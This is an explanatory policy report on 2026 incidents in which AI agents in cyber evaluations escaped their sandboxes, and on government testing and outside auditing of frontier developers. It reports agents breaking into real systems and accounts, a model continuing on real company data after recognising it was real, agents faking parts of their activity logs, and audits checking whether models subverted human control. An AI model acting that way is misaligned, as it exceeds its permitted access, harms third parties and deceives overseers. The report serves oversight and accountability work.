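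Even the break-in did not count, according to California officials. SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers leaves out "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this as excluding the test OpenAI was running. The exclusion looks narrower, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported, but the state would still have had to show that this deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

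OpenAI's account grew as it investigated. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that a "pre-release model" had taken part. A week later it clarified that this was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release. SB 53 would therefore never have required a transparency report on the model that did most of the damage. The same update disclosed that agents had got into four accounts on other services. Some correction is normal in an investigation, but OpenAI may also have left things out. Mission Local cites a later Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a hijacked German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

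Anthropic found its incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them.

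The cause was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its Claude models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access, and they mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third model, a research prototype, stopped once it realised its target was real.

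The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery achieves little if nobody checks the logs. The case is also a strong argument for public reporting, because Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with the state of California.

When KQED covered the OpenAI case in July, Google DeepMind had disclosed no similar event, though KQED pointed out that one might still have occurred. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own.

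### How regulators responded

European Commission officials said the EU learned of both cases before the public did, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a company that misled customers about its safeguards, but no general federal AI law requires companies to report a break-in within days.

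The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only the requests. The AI Act exempts some research, and the companies could argue that the exemption covers their tests. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts agree, European law could apply to a dangerous model that its developer never intended to sell.

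## Government testing before release

Incident reports and safety reports contain only what a company knows and chooses to write down. Officials can learn more by testing the model themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department, does this in the United States, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does it in Britain. Both test models by agreement with developers, often before public release. Neither can force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

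### From the agreement to the release

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the centre's parent institute. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements under the Biden administration, and the centre has renegotiated its older partnerships to fit current policy. The announcement sets no minimum time for a test and does not commit the companies to submitting every model.

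The company then supplies a version of the model for testing. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it mostly measures the safeguards. Officials also want to know what someone who stole the weights could do with the model, and NIST says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The version supplied may also be unfinished, as it was when outsiders tested Gemini 3 Pro.

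Officials give the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and connect it to the tools it needs. Specialists from across the US government can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Governments have an advantage over private testers because they can base a test on secrets about nuclear weapons or military networks that few company employees are allowed to see.

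The evaluators tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides how to respond. NIST calls the changes that may follow "voluntary product improvements". A company might add a filter, delay the release or go ahead without changes.

OpenAI itself decided whether to release its Astra models. Before releasing the first one, it wrote that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. It had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". OpenAI now rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and has released them with safeguards.

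The public may learn nothing from government testing. NIST said in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but the announcement does not list the models or the results.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish reports on what some leading models could do. In June, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) described press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

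The centre also had no permanent director. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which fits President Trump's preferred term for AI.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think a closer link could bring the centre more money and influence.

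Confidential testing can still help, because a developer can fix a problem that the public never hears about. But nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether those 40 evaluations found serious problems, or whether anyone fixed them.

### Britain's institute and Google DeepMind

AISI is better funded and still publishes. Google DeepMind has worked with it on testing since the institute began in November 2023. Isaac and Larter (2025) announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* on 11 December 2025 that Google DeepMind and AISI had signed a new memorandum of understanding, which extends the partnership from testing to research.

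Under the memorandum, Google DeepMind will share some of its private models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two will publish joint reports. One project concerns how to monitor a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. Another examines how a model might harm a user's wellbeing while following instructions correctly. A third will use simulated work tasks to predict AI's effects on jobs.

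Better monitoring would be useful in almost any test, but the announcement contains no promise to give AISI every new model before release or to publish what the institute finds. Isaac and Larter write that Google DeepMind has partnered with AISI since 2023 to test its "most capable models". These apparently include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute received only after the public did.

AISI has also had trouble containing models. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs they used it to go beyond their task.

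AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had since tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them, and that it could now resume most of its testing. A company with a model ready in September would have had to wait for the riskiest tests or release the model without them, and British law did not require it to wait.

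### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, is one of the most detailed accounts so far of a government test. It describes how OpenAI's two Astra models broke into a simulated company network without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI simulation, of a small, weakly defended network.

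Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and did not deliberately include a way to breach it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the network's defences, including separate Windows account systems for the corporate, management and research divisions, a dedicated computer for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Diario TI reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

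Each model started with no passwords, on an attacker's computer connected to the network. AISI's only instruction was to get the password hash of the research system's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
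| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short one more run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would still succeed every time in about one of every 20 sets of 12 runs. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is far too large to be due to chance.

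The models also surprised AISI with how they succeeded. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. It had expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

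- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), stresses.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team to notice the intruder and respond.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
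- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

A mistake by AISI also helped the models. AISI had meant them to break in through the company's outward-facing computers first, but a misconfigured router let them send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems immediately. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they can get in. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

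Other conditions may have held the models back. Help Net Security reports that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. AISI had also disabled internet access. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* in The Straits Times.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thinks the newest models can probably break into some British organisations on their own.

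Haigh expects models with downloadable weights to reach this level during 2027, which makes the test without safeguards more important. OpenAI can block a user who tries to attack a hospital with Astra, but nobody can block a criminal who has a copy of an equally capable model and has removed its safeguards.

The result also supports OpenAI's rating. Under its framework, a model can reach the critical level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The Astra models did something close to this, but in a simulation that AISI had accidentally made easier.

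AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model in mid-November. The public saw the results about two weeks after the launch. That is late for anyone deciding whether to use the model or how to prepare for it, but much better than CAISI's silence. AISI named the model and disclosed the number of runs, the conditions and its own mistake, so readers can judge the result.

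### The executive order of June 2026

While CAISI was losing influence, the White House set up a separate process for early access. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework with AI developers. The order does not mention CAISI and lists its parent institute only as a body to consult.

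The agencies also had to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, which the director of the NSA uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the process. CAISI's agreements, which deal with national security more broadly, could still cover it.

A participating developer gives the government a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners may be banks, utilities or security companies that receive the model weeks before anybody else, so the government could finish its test long before the public release. If the developer kept training the model in the meantime, it would release a version the government had not tested. News coverage often describes the period as 30 days before release, which suggests a release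 to the public.

An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The shorter period was a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. The government also helps choose the trusted partners, and the order sets no criteria for doing so. The choice could matter commercially because an early partner can use the model to find and fix flaws in its systems before its competitors can.

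The order explicitly rules out any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. Even if the NSA concluded that a model was extremely dangerous, the order would give it no power to stop the release.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House briefed companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not seen the details until then.

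More than a month later, the public still could not read the White House framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published on 10 September, reported that companies did not have to publish their results or say whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra.

A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that has never seen the rules can hardly decide whether to follow them, while Google and OpenAI can plan their releases around them.

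The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the Trump administration's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But by early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework had still not been published by then.

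Journalists have reported some details of the tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as assessments of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Politico's sources said the process would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones.

There is a case for some secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the government has little to hide so far, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the process exists mainly to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. If that is right, the process is closer to intelligence gathering than to a safety check, and a company's participation should not reassure the public.

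Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details must stay classified, such as those that would help an attacker, but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. This is the more convincing position, because a hacker would gain almost nothing from knowing which kinds of models the government tests, and without that information nobody can check whether the government treats companies alike.

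### How voluntary is it?

A company can legally refuse to take part, but according to the analysis on Mondaq, refusing could damage its reputation and attract scrutiny on national security grounds. The analysis suggests that the process may be close to compulsory for the largest developers.

The June order cannot block a release, but the government has other ways to hold up a model. Homeland Security News Wire cites the export controls that the administration placed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a case of the government judging a model unsafe for release. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology abroad, so they could cost a developer with customers around the world a great deal of money.

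Secrecy makes this informal power easier to abuse. Homeland Security News Wire warns that people may suspect a company won approval through cronyism or its political standing, or that officials held back a model to punish its developer. Either suspicion can do harm even if it is false, because an honest official cannot disprove it when the criteria are secret. A company that believes the government has treated it unfairly also has no published rule to cite.

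The White House moved further towards trusting the companies in September. On the 29th, six of them signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called this "self-policing". The Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. The result combines light formal rules with strong informal pressure, and a developer cannot easily predict which it will face.

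### Europe can demand a test

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, lets its AI Office do so when the information a developer has provided is not enough to show whether it complies with the law. The office may also investigate the most capable models for risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists.

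The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It must give reasons and a deadline, and it can fine a company that refuses. A developer in Europe therefore has less choice about testing than one in the United States, but the rules are public and it can challenge a decision in court.

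Under this power, the Commission may evaluate a model but does not have to, and a developer can release its model once it has sent in its Model Report, without waiting for approval. The Commission will need enough skilled staff to use the power well. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and an office without its own tests would have to borrow them or hire someone who has them. Some American lawmakers want to go further and make testing before release compulsory.

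### Government tests of Gemini 4

Google said Gemini 4 Argon was part of the American process. Cybersecurity defenders received the model on 30 September. If the government counted them as trusted partners and used its full 30 days, it would have received Argon by 31 August.

AISI had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for the last weeks before that release. Even if it had Argon in September, it probably could not have run all its usual cyber tests in time. It could have run them before the wider release on 13 October, or tested other risks.

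Google's later models came out so quickly that 30-day tests would have overlapped. Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, so the government would have needed the model by 19 October for a full test, before Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon. However, the American process may not cover Neon, because Politico's sources said that only the top models would count and Neon is a mid-tier model.

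CAISI no longer publishes its findings, and the published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models in future, so a comparable result for Gemini may still appear.

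## Outside auditors and the access they need

AISI's tests measured what the Astra models could do inside a simulated network. They could not show whether OpenAI monitors its own agents carefully or publicly reports all its failures. Outside auditors have to examine the company as well as its models to find that out.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

A tester gives a model tasks and records what it does. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outside groups to use their own methods to assess the model's skill at deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Such results apply only to the version tested, under the conditions of the test.

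An auditor checks whether a company's claims are true and whether it has kept its promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines the practice as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", along with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on information that is not public. An audit may include tests, but it can also cover who can copy the model weights, what happens when an employee raises a warning, and how the company uses models it has not released.

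A model can pass every test while its developer keeps the weights on a poorly protected server. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company from one part of it. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers and would benefit if more companies had to hire auditors. This is a reason to treat its case for auditing with some caution, although few people outside such groups know auditing work well enough to describe it in detail.

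### An audit step by step

Suppose a developer claims that a human expert reviews every change that AI makes to its training code. The auditor and the company first agree on the audit's scope, including which teams, code and months it will cover. If the scope includes only the training code, the auditor will not see whether AI has also been rewriting the monitoring software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected.

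Auditors also need a standard to judge the company against. Without one, "review" could mean that a specialist read every line or that somebody clicked "approve" after ten seconds. The standard may come from a law, the company's own framework or good practice at other companies. A company that chooses the standard can choose one it already meets, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria.

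The auditor then gets access to the records, perhaps on the company's own computers and under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose there were 10,000 changes, too many to investigate individually. The auditor picks 200 at random and finds that 14 of them, or 7%, had no real review. The true share is probably between 4% and 11%. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a company could select 200 changes that were properly reviewed.

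Even a random sample with no failures would leave some doubt. In that case, dividing 3 by the sample size gives a rough upper limit on the true failure rate, with 95% confidence. Here that limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, so the auditor could have missed as many as 150 unreviewed changes.

The auditor shows the company a draft report of the findings. The company might reply that 5 of the 14 changes were in test files that never ran. The auditor should correct the report if the company can prove this, but should not change a conclusion just because the company dislikes it.

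METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example of this exchange. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), the evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and wrote that it expected Anthropic to change the public report along the same lines. Because METR published both reviews, readers can see how the reviewers' opinion changed during the exchange.

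Finally, the auditor publishes a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and perhaps a regulator get the full text. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to lapse automatically once the facts behind it change. A March audit of code review has little value in June if a new team of AI agents has taken over the work.

### What each level of access can check

How much an auditor can establish depends on what the company lets them see. Each level of access in the table lets an auditor check a claim that they could not check with the level listed above it.

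| Access | A claim it can check | Why less access is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | "Our chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent." | Without access, an outsider has only the company's word |
| The model without its safeguards | "The model does not know how to make one." | A refusal looks the same whether the model cannot help or will not |
| Weights | "We removed that knowledge from the model." | The model may only have learned to hide it. With the weights, a tester can retrain it briefly and see whether the knowledge returns |
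| Internal documents and logs | "We ran every test our framework requires and reported all the failures." | Weights contain no record of which tests the company ran |
| Staff interviews | "Nobody put pressure on the safety team to approve the release." | Documents usually record an approval but not the pressure behind it |

More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. An auditor who interviews fifty employees but has no access to the model cannot check what information it contains. An auditor with only the weights would have missed the alarm that OpenAI's staff dismissed before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor with the logs could see that they dismissed it, but would probably have to ask them why.

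Each extra level also gives the company more to lose if something leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise documents that the auditors are not allowed to read. This would protect the secrets, but the auditors would have to trust the summary.

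### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

AAL-1 corresponds to best practice in January 2026, when the paper was written. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

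At AAL-3 the auditor takes even less for granted, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet. To reach AAL-4, an auditor would have to know that the logs were complete, that the model being examined was the one in use, and that the company was not training another model elsewhere. Some tools for this are at an early stage, including secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read.

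AAL-4 is a very high standard, since even financial auditors do not promise to catch every fraud. But the lower levels work best with companies that are basically honest, and the public would most want audits of dishonest ones.

### The European rule on outside evaluators

The European Code of Practice requires outside testing but not an audit. A signatory such as Google must have qualified, independent evaluators test its most capable models for the severe risks the Code covers, in addition to its own testing. It must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources.

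Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip the outside tests if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of nothing else that makes it riskier. This exception is reasonable for small updates, and a much more capable model should not qualify.

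A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it looked for them early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse because the developer judges who is qualified. Still, the developer must justify the decision in its Model Report. Several groups have already tested Gemini, so Google would have trouble persuading the AI Office that nobody is qualified to do so.

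### METR moves into Anthropic

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The companies then had to negotiate terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

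Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

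The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify doing so. METR keeps the team separate even from its other researchers who work with Anthropic.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks to spot dangerous risk-taking early. It admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for the state, and the bank cannot end the arrangement.

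Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. In the bottom tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier for now. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

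### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their roles. METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the company trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training and publish its findings, but its work is closer to consulting than to auditing because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

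Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to check that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

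UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the researchers' access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat system. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more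 people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on interviews could matter a lot. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that colleagues routinely ignore a certain alarm. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and the logs are unclear, Apollo cannot disclose what the engineer said. It can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

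| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | SecureBio at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to publish | METR | Apollo | Anthropic |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the findings | Publication needs approval |
| What the evaluator can do about it | Question the redactions publicly | Explain how they affect its conclusions | No public right of reply so far |
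| Delay | No such right reported | OpenAI can request one | Until Anthropic approves |

Delays matter because a finding that arrives after a model's release cannot influence the decision to release it. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow timely publication, private interviews with staff and openness about any limits on access.

### What METR found at Anthropic

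METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report five days after the October announcement, but had done the work under older and weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

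In the section the reviewers examined, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment.

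Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The reassurance from limited abilities will not last, because Anthropic keeps making its models more capable.

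The reviewers also changed their view after reading examples that appear only in the internal version of Anthropic's report. They concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an equally careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring. The case is good evidence that outsiders need to see unredacted reports, and these reviewers did not need access to a model to reach their conclusion.

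METR had far more access when it studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it examined internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes some disagreement within METR's team.

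This time the public could check much less of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap" and so increase the danger METR is worried about. That is plausible, but the secrecy also protects a valuable commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

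Anthropic let METR publish a disagreement. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Deep access therefore gave the public a useful second opinion from people who had seen the data, but readers mostly have to take METR's reasons on trust.

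### What Google has agreed to

Google has not announced any embedded evaluators. The closest equivalent is a pilot that METR ran with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026 to assess the risk that AI agents used inside the companies were misaligned. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought. METR states that the companies withheld no other information important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

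This was more than Google's usual outside testing, because it covered models in use within the company. But it lasted a month, while METR's staff have desks at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Google also signed the White House accord in September. Google has therefore promised independent evaluations of some kind, but it could keep that promise with much less access than Anthropic has given METR.

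### Two earlier experiments with Google

DeepMind once had a standing panel of outside reviewers. In 2016 its health division appointed nine unpaid reviewers, including the editor of *The Lancet*. The division was building Streams, an app to alert British hospital staff to kidney injuries. The reviewers could examine the division's work, commission experts with a budget from DeepMind, and publish a report every year.

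The reviewers used this freedom in their second report, in June 2018, which raised concerns about DeepMind Health's ties to its parent company, Alphabet, and about the power it might gain over the health service. But journalists had exposed the division's most serious problem before the panel existed: its access to about 1.6 million patients' records from the Royal Free hospital trust in London. The British data protection regulator ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law by sharing them.

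In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. The company said it had designed the panel for a British organisation and that the team now had global plans. Nobody outside the company could stop the panel from ending just as its warnings about Alphabet became most relevant, though there is no proof that DeepMind wanted to be rid of its critics. The same could happen to METR and Apollo today, since no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep working with them.

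The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, including YouTube and Google Search, to have an independent auditor check at least once a year how they meet their duties on matters such as illegal content and advertising. The auditor may demand data, enter premises and ask questions. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the overall result is not positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, and may remove confidential parts only from the public version.

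Google still chooses and pays the auditor. However, the auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or do so in the following 12, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest but do less to address vague standards. For example, a platform must reduce "systemic risks", and the auditor has to decide how much reduction is enough, often starting from benchmarks that the company uses itself. Auditors of AI developers will have the same difficulty with frameworks that set no numerical limit on risk.

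### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to keep that client happy. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Illinois will let AI developers hire their own auditors from 2028, so those auditors could face the same pressure.

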